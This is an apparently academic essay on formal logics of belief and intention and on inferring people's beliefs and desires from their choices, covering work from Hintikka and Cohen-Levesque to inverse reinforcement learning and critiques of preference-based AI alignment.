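Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed adding awareness, so that someone explicitly believes *p* if *p* is true in all the compatible worlds and she is aware of *p*. This works well for ideas she has never come across. A child who has never heard of exponents doesn't believe Fermat's theorem because she isn't aware of it. But a mathematician in 1900 was aware of the theorem and still didn't know whether to believe it. To handle his case, "aware of" has to mean something like "has worked out", so the logician must know what the mathematician has worked out before writing the formula.

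Another repair is to allow impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic fail. If one of the worlds compatible with the mathematician's beliefs is a world where Peano's axioms are true and Fermat's theorem is false, he can believe the axioms without believing the theorem. However, if we allow every impossible world, believing one thing never implies believing another. Someone could believe that the flight is full and late without believing that it is full. Allowing only worlds whose contradictions are too subtle for the believer to notice doesn't solve the problem either, because a proof of Fermat's theorem consists of many small steps, each obvious to an expert. An expert who believed the axioms and whatever obviously followed from her beliefs would still have to believe the theorem.

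Kurt Konolige gave up worlds and treated beliefs as stored sentences. His believer has a base set of sentences, Δ, and a set of rules for reasoning, ρ, and she believes whatever she can derive from Δ using ρ:

B(*p*) if and only if *p* is in close(Δ, ρ)

In Konolige's model, a person who has never learned to argue by contradiction lacks that rule. The model is close to how the handwritten booking program works, and Wooldridge and Jennings commend it as a direct model of such programs. As a model of people, it has two problems. First, Konolige assumed for simplicity that a believer applies her rules wherever she can, so a chain of a thousand steps is no harder for her than a single step. Second, treating beliefs as sentences divides them too finely. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" are different sentences, so Konolige's believer can believe one without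 the other unless she has a rule connecting them.

Theories that let formulas refer to other formulas can also run into paradox, as Richard Montague showed in 1963. An example is the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, so nobody would know it. Therefore nobody knows it, which is what the sentence says, so we have proved it. In a theory where people know whatever anyone can prove, it follows that somebody knows the sentence, which is a contradiction.

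All three repairs can describe a person who has missed a consequence of her beliefs, but they can't predict which consequences she will miss, because that depends on her education, her memory and how tired she is.

### Superman and Clark Kent

Ordinary logic allows us to replace a name with another name for the same thing. If Clark Kent weighs 100 kilos and Clark Kent is Superman, then Superman weighs 100 kilos. With beliefs this goes wrong:

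1. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly.
2. Superman is Clark Kent.
3. So Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly.

Both premises are true in the story, but the conclusion is false because Lois believes her colleague Clark is an ordinary man. The same kind of inference fails for desires. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother.

Frege pointed out that someone could believe that the morning star is a planet without believing it of the evening star, even though both are the planet Venus. He distinguished a name's reference (the thing it stands for) from its sense (the way it presents that thing), and held that the sense is what matters in a report of someone's beliefs.

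Possible worlds can represent some cases in which two descriptions of the same thing can't be swapped in a report of someone's beliefs. If a stargazer doesn't know that the bright body she sees in the morning is the one she sees in the evening, some worlds compatible with her beliefs contain two different bodies. The descriptions pick out different things in those worlds, so we can't swap them. Proper names are harder. Saul Kripke argued that a name picks out the same individual in every possible world. If he was right and Superman is Clark Kent, no possible world matches Lois's belief that they are two men. We would have to represent her beliefs with impossible worlds or stored sentences, and accept the drawbacks of whichever we chose.

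People sometimes make the substitution deliberately. If Lois hopes to have dinner with Superman, a friend who knows the secret might say that she wants to have dinner with Clark and doesn't realise it. The remark is true in one sense and false in another. A logician can write a separate formula for each reading, but has to know which one the speaker meant.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Intentions also involve time and commitment, so a logic of intention needs more than a logic of belief. In the best-known attempt, Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined intention in terms of belief, choice and time. They wanted the three roles that Bratman had described to follow from the definition. Out of all the futures she believes possible, a person chooses those that fit her goals. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*,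 set the definition out, she has a *persistent goal* that *p* if three conditions hold:

1. She believes that *p* is not true now.
2. In every future she has chosen, *p* becomes true later.
3. Before she gives up condition 2, she will come to believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be.

The first condition means that an agent can't pursue what she thinks she already has. The second makes *p* a goal, and because she chooses only among futures she believes possible, she can't have a goal that she is sure will fail. The third is the commitment. If the traveller tries to phone her sister and gets no answer, she still believes that a call is possible and hasn't happened, so she keeps the goal and is likely to try again.

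In Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent *intends to do* an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing she was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents, such as when Louis ran over and killed his uncle without believing he was about to kill him. They defined intending an outcome similarly, as having a persistent goal of having brought it about by some action that the agent expected to have that effect.

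The third condition describes a single-minded person, who would still travel to Vienna even if her meeting there were cancelled. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version in which she may also drop the goal when she stops believing in the reason for it. This version is much closer to how people behave, provided we can say in advance what her reasons are, although people also abandon plans on a whim.

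In 1992 Munindar Singh raised three objections, which Creel and colleagues accept and try to meet.

* From the definition and some background assumptions, Cohen and Levesque had proved that certain persistent goals come true. The proof doesn't require the person to do anything. If she has a persistent goal that it will rain, is never wrong about rain, and doesn't decide beforehand that rain is impossible, then it will rain.
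* Nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has done so, and by the first condition he can't have a persistent goal of having done what he has just done.
* A person can't pursue two plans at once unless she already knows in what order she will take all the steps.

Creel and colleagues answer the first objection by assuming that people don't put off acting forever. For the second, they attach an expected result to each intended action. The lumberjack wants a deeper cut from each stroke, so he isn't intending the same thing twice. For the third, they distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from the strong intention of someone who believes she is carrying out her plan right now. These changes are sensible, and Bratman's account of partial plans needed the distinction between weak and strong intention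 anyway. Creel and colleagues concede that their version still treats people as logically omniscient and doesn't fully solve the problem of side effects.

### The patient who doesn't intend the pain

The side-effect problem is easiest to see at the dentist's. A patient intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that fillings always hurt. She foresees the pain but doesn't intend it. Let *f* be "she has the filling" and *h* be "it hurts":

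1. She has *f* as a goal, so *f* is true in every future she has chosen.
2. She believes that fillings always hurt, so *f* → *h* is true in every future she believes possible.
3. Every future she has chosen is one she believes possible, so *f* → *h* is true in every chosen future.
4. So *h* is true in every chosen future, and pain is one of her goals.

This argument is the same as the one for logical omniscience, but with goals in place of beliefs. The third line comes from Cohen and Levesque's rule about which futures a person can choose. Under the same rule, she has the goal that the sun will rise tomorrow, since she believes it will.

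Cohen and Levesque replied that pain may be one of her goals, but not a persistent one. Suppose the dentist tells her about a new anaesthetic, and she stops believing that the filling will hurt. Her chosen futures then no longer include pain, although she never came to believe that she was in pain or that she would never be in pain. This violates the third condition, so she never intended the pain.

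Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) objects that this works only if the patient changes her mind at some point. If she never stops believing that fillings hurt, she still has pain as a persistent goal. It would be strange if her intentions at the dentist's today depended on what she will learn about anaesthetics in ten years.

They treated intention as a basic attitude, not one defined in terms of the others. They also replaced single futures with trees, whose branches stand for the things a person could do next. There is a tree for each way she thinks the world might be. Each of these belief trees must have a goal tree, which is the same tree with some branches cut off, and each goal tree must have an intention tree, made by cutting off more. But there can also be goal trees that don't come from any belief tree. If the filling is painless in one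 of these, *h* isn't true in all her goal trees, so it isn't a goal, however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt.

This blocks the inference from intending the filling to intending the pain, but only by including a tree that the patient believes to be impossible, and it is unclear what fact about her that tree represents. Rao and Georgeff proved that someone can intend the filling without intending the pain. Their logic also allows a masochist who intends both, but it does not explain how the two patients differ.

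The solution also did not fully capture what Bratman called the asymmetry thesis. He held that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that you won't do it, but that you can rationally intend it without believing that you will. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) admit that their trees capture only a weak form of this thesis. They say that Cohen and Levesque's approach captures some aspects of it faithfully but doesn't solve all the side-effect problems, and they try to combine the two approaches.

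Even with trees, these logics imply that a person intends everything that follows logically from what she intends. If the patient intends to have a tooth filled, she also intends that a tooth exist, and she intends every truth of logic. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, stopped using this whole family of logics to represent intention and argued that the result was much simpler. Chen and Liu (1999), in *A Logic of Intention*, also attributed the problem to the possible-worlds treatment itself, and designed a logic without it that excludes nearly all side effects from what a person intends.

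I think the difficulty arises because the filling and the pain play different roles in the patient's planning, which a set of futures doesn't represent.

A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes it will hurt, looks for a way to get the filling and books another appointment if the first falls through. She doesn't look for ways to be in pain, and she won't ask the dentist to drill again if it doesn't hurt. Rao and Georgeff note that she can decide to bring a strong painkiller because she believes she will be in pain. If she intended the pain, that intention would rule out the painkiller. She also doesn't intend the pain under the causal test of Ward and colleagues, because she would still have the tooth filled if she were going to be in pain anyway.

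The link between intention and action is also hard to formalize. Rao and Georgeff assume that a person who intends a basic action now will attempt it, so their logic cannot describe someone who intends to get out of bed now but stays there. They also assume that everyone eventually gives up each intention. Since a blindly committed person gives one up only when she believes she has succeeded, she must eventually believe this. A man blindly committed to finding Atlantis must therefore come to believe he has found it, even if he never looks for it. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded in 1995 that nobody had satisfactorily formalized the relationship, because an intention makes an action more likely without guaranteeing it.

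### When neither yes nor no is right

Logicians can keep improving these definitions, but some critics doubt that there is always a definite attitude for a formula to describe. Schwitzgebel has argued since 2001 that people are often in between believing something and not believing it. For example, a man once knew his college roommate's surname. Decades later, he would pick it out of a list and he sometimes recalls it in conversation, but he can't remember it when his wife asks, and there was no particular day on which he stopped believing that it was his roommate's name.

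In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, a professor sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is regularly surprised when a Black student says something clever. It is misleading to say either that she believes in equal intelligence or that she doesn't, but on Hintikka's definition one of the two must be true. The usual logic of belief also has the rule that if she doesn't believe something, she believes that she doesn't, which is false of someone like the professor.

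The word "bald" also has borderline cases and is still useful, so a logician might defend "believes" in the same way. That defence works for the roommate's name, which we forget gradually. It is weaker for the professor, because she fully has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others. Whether to call her a believer depends on whether we want to predict her lectures or her grading. Giving the belief a probability, as some models of choice do, wouldn't help much either, because having only some of the dispositions isn't the same as being 50 per cent confident.

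A newer formalism comes closer to Schwitzgebel's picture. In *Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention*, Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier treat a standing belief as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and distinguish it from the mental process that occurs when something triggers it. John believes that a button turns on his heater even while he sleeps, and the belief becomes active when he feels cold and wonders what to do. But they mostly describe "sure-fire" dispositions, which always take effect when triggered. The man's memory of the surname takes effect only sometimes, which is why we hesitate to call it a belief.

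### Skill, interpretation and the use of plans

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), thought formulas miss most of what people know. In his view, a beginner at chess follows rules, but a master sees what to do. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart once had an international master, Julio Kaplan, add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player's games are weak evidence, and they show only that Kaplan didn't need to reason consciously, since he could have been following rules unconsciously.

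Dreyfus's argument about background is stronger. To apply a rule such as "keep a polite distance", a person has to recognise which situations call for it, and a crowded lift doesn't. If she needed another rule for that, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on. At some point she must just know what to do, and Dreyfus held that this know-how isn't a further set of beliefs. A logician can reply that the regress ends in a mechanism rather than a rule, as it does in a computer. But then her behaviour depends partly on the mechanism, and we couldn't predict it from a complete list of her beliefs alone.

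Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated early program that carried out typed commands about toy blocks, came to similar doubts about meaning. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores imagine someone asking whether there is any water in the refrigerator and being told, "Yes, in the cells of the eggplant." The answer is true if "water" means H₂O, but useless to someone who is thirsty. Winograd and Flores concluded that what a sentence means depends on the concerns of the people using it, and that nobody can spell them all out beforehand. This matters for every formula above, because each starts with a *p* whose meaning somebody has already settled.

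For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, which treated whatever they did as a step in a plan for making copies. The system could detect little more than button presses and changes in the machine's state. If users misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something that fitted the plan, it went on to the next step, and they discovered the mistake only later. Suchman argued that plans are resources for action and do not control it in detail. She compared them to a canoeist's thoughts before running rapids. He may decide to keep left and pass between two rocks, which helps him get into a good position to use his skill, but once he is in the current he relies on the skill itself.

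Her criticism is a strong objection to the view that people carry out plans as computers run programs, but a much weaker one to Bratman's account of partial plans. It still limits what we can calculate from a plan. Even if a formula correctly records the canoeist's intention to keep left, we can't calculate from it which way he will lean.

### How far idealisation goes

Defenders of these logics can accept much of this and reply that every model leaves things out. Physicists learn a great deal from calculations that assume frictionless slopes. Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an *approximation* to a theory of human action. Human counterexamples can't refute a specification, because it doesn't describe people. The principles have done well as specifications, and Creel and colleagues cite an industrial robotics application and STEAM,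 a system for coordinating teams of programs, among the work that drew on them.

The approximation also works for people when the reasoning is short and the stakes are clear. Anna believes that Ben knows his own card, and a traveller who believes that her meeting is in Vienna and that Vienna is in Austria probably believes that her meeting is in Austria.

A physicist who leaves friction out of a calculation can measure it and put it back, but nobody has a general formula for how far a person falls short of logical omniscience. Some codes are secure only because of that shortfall. They rely on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. The primes follow from the number by arithmetic, so a logically omniscient spy who had read the number would know them. We therefore can't explain why such codes protect anything with a model in which everyone sees every consequence of what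 they know.

Some logicians say instead that the formulas describe what a rational person *ought* to believe. The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that nobody ought to form beliefs about trivial consequences. Someone who believes that the flight is full has no reason to form the belief that either the flight is full or the moon is made of cheese. A weaker version avoids this objection because it requires only that she not deny what plainly follows from her beliefs. That is a good standard for criticising her reasoning, but her program can't use it to work out what she actually believes.

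Idealising also doesn't help to choose the *p*. The traveller asked to be in Vienna "by Friday evening". The program can use a logic to derive what follows if a landing at 11:40 p.m. counts and what follows if it doesn't, but it has to ask her or look at the flights she has chosen before to find out which she meant.

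## Inferring human beliefs and desires from choices

The traveller's past bookings may show what she means by "Friday evening". If she has twice paid extra to land before eight, a flight that lands at 11:40 p.m. is probably too late for her. Economists and philosophers have worked out how far this kind of inference can go. In their best-known results, if a person's choices are orderly enough, an observer can use those choices alone to assign numbers to how likely she thinks each event is and how much she wants each outcome.

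### From choices to numbers

In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists thought that choices could reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices as well as 100, 0 and −8 do. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices between gambles reveal more than this order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares their method to marking a scale on a thermometer.

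Suppose the traveller likes a direct flight best, a flight with a stop second and the night bus least.

1. Give the night bus a utility of 0 and the direct flight a utility of 1. These numbers are as arbitrary as 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water.
2. Offer her a choice between the flight with a stop and a lottery in which she gets either the direct flight or the night bus.
3. Change the odds of the lottery until she doesn't care which of the two she gets.

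If a traveler is indifferent between a flight with a stop and a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the direct flight, the flight with a stop has a utility of 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 0, or 0.2.

The method works only if her preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms. She must be able to compare any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If she ranks B between A and C, she must like some lottery between A and C more than B, and another less. Replacing a prize in a lottery with one she likes at least as much must never make the lottery worse to her. She must also care only about the final odds, not how many draws it takes to reach them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she meets these conditions if and only if her ranking of lotteries matches their average utility under some utility function. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Mazeika and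 colleagues fitted utilities of this kind to language models' choices, allowing for noise.

Lotteries have known odds, but rain and delays don't. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that needs no known odds. He treated an act as a list of what it would lead to in each state the world might be in. If a person's preferences among acts meet a longer list of axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities *p* that, with some utility function *u*, makes her prefer act *f* to act *g* exactly when

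the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all states *s* > the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*g*(*s*)) over all states *s*

Here *f*(*s*) is what *f* leads to in state *s*. Her choices thus seem to supply both her beliefs (*p*) and her desires (*u*).

Philosophers have used such theorems to argue that rational people *ought* to maximise expected utility, and also to measure what people believe and want. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticises decision theorists for rarely distinguishing the two projects. A booking program needs to measure what a traveller believes and wants, so her actual preferences must satisfy the axioms. People's preferences often don't. The textbook's example is Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying at home would be cowardly. No utility function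 fits this cycle. We could remove the cycle by counting "home, after refusing the mountains" and "home, after refusing Rome" as different outcomes. But if we may always split outcomes like this, no choice can break an axiom. To know which splits are justified, we need to know what Maurice cares about, which is what we wanted to learn from his choices.

### Why a representation need not describe the mind

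Obeying every axiom implies only that the traveller chooses *as if* she had these probabilities and utilities. The textbook lists as a separate premise the claim that von Neumann's method yields the agent's true utility function.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose each probability *p* is replaced with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that a 50 per cent chance becomes 5.5. The rule for combining beliefs with desires then changes from adding up *p* × *u*, where *u* is how much the agent desires an outcome, to adding up *b* × *u* − *u*. Since *b* × *u* − *u* equals 9 × *p* × *u*, the new rule ranks every option exactly as before.

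The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes two reactions. Constructivists regard the numbers as a summary of her preferences, so they consider both versions equally good and see nothing further to discover. Realists think that degrees of belief are psychological states that help to cause preferences, so they have to say whether *p* and *b* describe different states. The paper defends a form of realism on which *p* and *b* are two notations for the same state, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. This answers Zynda's example well, because *p* and *b* rank events in the same order of probability. But some rival accounts of a person's choices disagree about which events she thinks likely, and a change of notation can't reconcile those.

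### One umbrella, two minds

Suppose a person takes an umbrella when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of rain as she sees it, *L* is the harm of getting wet and *c* is the cost of carrying the umbrella. Let *c* be 2. If she puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and the harm at 10, she takes the umbrella because 3 is more than 2. If she thinks rain very unlikely, at 0.05, but would hate to get wet, at 60, the product is also 3 and she takes it too. Watching her with heavier and lighter umbrellas doesn't help, because both versions of her leave the umbrella behind as soon as *c* exceeds 3.

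We could offer her a bet instead. If she puts the chance of rain at 0.3, she should pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if it rains, and if she puts it at 0.05, only 5 cents. But this assumes that a euro is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. She would also pay 30 cents if she put the chance at 0.05 but a euro were worth about eight times as much to her in the rain, perhaps because she would need it for the tram.

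*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general method for replacing the probabilities *p* with almost any other set *p*′ without changing any choice. The method multiplies the utility of everything that happens in a given state by *p*/*p*′ for that state, which cancels out the change in probability. In the umbrella case, lowering the probability from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies the harm by 6, from 10 to 60. Savage's theorem picks out a single *p* only because it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

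Davidson's interpreter, who had to assign beliefs and desires together, faced the same trade-off. A realist can reduce it with evidence other than choices. If the woman with the umbrella has just read a forecast giving a 30 per cent chance of rain, 0.3 is a much better guess for her probability of rain than 0.05, because forecasts normally affect what people believe about the weather and not how much they dislike getting wet.

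Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to work out what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical program that has learned how well two treatments work. The first helps 40 per cent of patients and the second 60 per cent, so the program prescribes the second. Some patients then also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one causal account that fits the entire record, the second treatment would help 80 per cent of these patients and the first only 20. Under another that fits equally well, the first would help 80 per cent and the second 40. The program's past decisions don't show which account it relies on. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions, especially if the new circumstances were already common in the record. Their mathematics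 would apply equally to an ideally rational doctor.

### Inverse planning

People constantly guess one another's beliefs and desires, often from a few seconds of behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer sees what somebody did and uses a model of how planners turn beliefs and desires into actions to work out which beliefs and desires would have led to it.

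Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested the idea with a story about food trucks. A hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

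Their model reaches the same conclusion with Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The model represents desires as utilities for the three trucks and beliefs as probabilities for what is in the far spot, and each step reduces utility slightly. The student usually takes the best step, given what he can see, but sometimes a worse one. His walk raises the same problem as the umbrella, since it makes sense if the chance of finding the Mexican truck, times how much more he would enjoy it, exceeds the utility lost by walking. A weak belief that the truck is there and a strong desire for its food explain the walk as well as a firm belief and a mild preference. The model keeps all the combinations it includes, starting with roughly equal probabilities for them and adjusting these as the student moves.

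Sixteen people watched animations of such walks. They rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he had believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues made 78 scenarios and analysed 73, leaving out five in which no rational student would have walked as he did. When they averaged the scenarios within seven types, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. They also compared the model with three simpler ones, scenario by scenario:

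| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's movements, with no planning | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model matches people's judgments only if it allows for false beliefs and takes the effort of walking into account. The comparison with movement cues is less decisive, because those cues predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, though only after Baker and colleagues had fitted ten weights to the ratings. In a second experiment, people had to work out from the student's path where three hidden food carts were. The cues did much worse there, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.91 for the full model.

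All these figures measure how well the model predicts what observers ascribe. They can't be used to check whether the ascriptions are true, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs or desires. Observers of a real student could agree with one another and with the model, and still be wrong about him. The five discarded scenarios also matter because real people do things that make no sense given what they want, and an observer who assumes they are rational will then ascribe the wrong desires.

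### When the person may be irrational

An observer who doesn't assume rationality has to work out two things at once: what the person wants, and how she gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that her behaviour cannot separate the two. They call the second one her planner, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Suppose the traveller always books evening flights and never dawn ones. At least three explanations fit:

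| Explanation | Utility of an evening flight | Utility of a dawn flight | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest utility |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest utility |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Books evening flights regardless of utility |

A program that accepted the anti-rational explanation would conclude that she wants dawn flights and keeps failing to book them. It might then book one for her. More observation wouldn't correct the mistake, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

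Scientists who face several explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and found that it doesn't help:

1. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The indifferent explanation is that program plus a line setting all utilities to zero, so it is close to the shortest possible.
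3. To turn the rational explanation into the anti-rational one, we add a minus sign to the utilities and another to the planner. The two are therefore about equally long.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the empty ones, because it would have to specify all her biases, including why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

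Assuming that a person is rational isn't enough to avoid empty explanations of her choices. We can describe anyone as perfectly rational by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, but this implies that she wanted to miss every flight she missed.

Nobody takes the anti-rational explanation seriously, but neither the data nor a preference for simpler explanations explains why. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity is an example. A program that infers what people want also needs such assumptions, and its designers have to supply them.

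### Replies that add assumptions

Most researchers in this field, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning, assume that people usually choose well but slip at random. The standard formula is

P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

When β is 0 she chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably she picks the best option. If two options have utilities of 1 and 0 and β is 2, she picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. Because β is never negative, the formula excludes the anti-rational traveller.

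However, many human errors aren't random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the nights and still misses the deadline. He underestimated the work, as people usually do. A program that instead assumed he was impatient for immediate pleasures might infer that he enjoys writing at night, and delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

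Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents with various biases moving around small grids, with no human participants, and measured how much of the available reward a program could collect after inferring what an agent wanted. A program that assumed a perfect planner collected 67 per cent on average, and one that assumed random slips collected 80. A program that first saw the agents pursue known goals collected about 90 per cent. One that had no known goals, but started from a near-perfect planner and adjusted it, collected 86. Without that starting point, it collected about 3 per cent, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. For agents that really did plan perfectly, the learned planners gave about 87 per cent, against 98 for an exact one. Shah and colleagues considered this loss greater than the benefit of learning biases.

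In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) don't model the planner. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so that it learns to infer goals directly from behaviour. The behaviour can be a clumsy attempt to reach the goal or a gesture that was never meant to reach it. They prove that with enough data their approach does as well as any method could, provided people behave the same way in training and in use. They also argue against guessing at people's biases, citing others' proof that in some settings an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals.

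This works well where an experimenter can set the goal, for example by asking someone to point at a cup. Nobody can set what the traveller wants from her life, so the labels would have to come from what she tells the researchers, and they would include any mistakes she makes about herself.

A different assumption comes from the idea, familiar from Bratman, that people have limited time to think. On "resource-rational" accounts, many apparent errors are sensible ways to save effort. A habit, for example, spares a person the effort of planning. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that a program could start from this assumption and give more weight to choices people make after long thought. They say this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The assumption does count against the anti-rational traveller, who thinks hard to get what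 she least wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered resource rationality in 2017, and thought it would be extremely difficult to use in practice. They also noted that explaining biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems assumes that people's goal is roughly to pass on their genes, which it isn't.

An observer can also look for evidence inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house. Bob has been betting confidently, but he can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. Her action is the same in both cases but the procedure in her head is different, so we could tell which explanation is right by reading that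 procedure. To do that, we would have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Researchers who use probes in language models have the same problem, and brains are harder to record and edit.

Irrationality sometimes makes inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards on either side. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, which reveals her preference, at least to an observer who already knows she is an optimist.

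### Preferences constructed on request

All these methods assume that the person has preferences before anyone asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment that makes this doubtful. They used pairs of bets of roughly equal average value, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. For example, a 90 per cent chance of 10 euros and a 10 per cent chance of 90 euros are both worth 9 euros on average. People often chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play. But when asked to put a price on each, the same people often put a higher price on the riskier one.

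No utility function fits both answers. If she values the long shot at 12 euros and the safe bet at 9, she should choose the long shot. Carelessness doesn't explain it well, because careless errors should go in both directions and these went mostly in one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it with real money at stake.

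The usual explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than looking up one they already have. Armstrong and Mindermann cite further evidence for this. In one study, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. In another, Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about which of two gambles it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds.

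If people do have a true preference and one of the two questions distorts it, deciding which question does so requires another normative assumption. The case that preferences are constructed is also weaker for familiar things. A woman who has caught forty dawn flights doesn't need to work out whether she likes them. The case is strongest for unusual trade-offs, such as how many euros an hour of her Friday is worth, where her answers would be most useful to a booking program.

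Reported beliefs also vary with how researchers ask for them. In Jessica's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience won't let a speaker use the word "beliefs" for language models, and he points out that people's beliefs aren't known to be stable either.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on much of this work to criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI. Preferentists treat people as roughly maximising a utility function, and expect an AI system to satisfy the preferences that function represents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a function leaves out too much.

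A utility function can't represent a person who is unable to compare two options. One example is someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one option, such as an extra hundred euros, would make her prefer that option, but it doesn't. She violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which requires a person to either prefer one of the two options or be indifferent between them.

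A preference also doesn't include the reason for it. The traveller may prefer evening flights because she hates getting up early or because she wants a full day at work. Whether the program should offer her a train that leaves at noon depends on which reason she has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by several standards, such as comfort and honesty, weighs those standards against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

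This picture of how people choose is more realistic, but it makes inference harder because more hidden factors could explain the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may not reveal what people mean by a standard such as helpfulness. They suggest using language models, which have learned from human writing how people use such words. They also want an AI assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects, instead of maximising its user's preferences. A booking program could then sensibly ask before making an unusual purchase, even if it had a precise estimate of its user's utilities.

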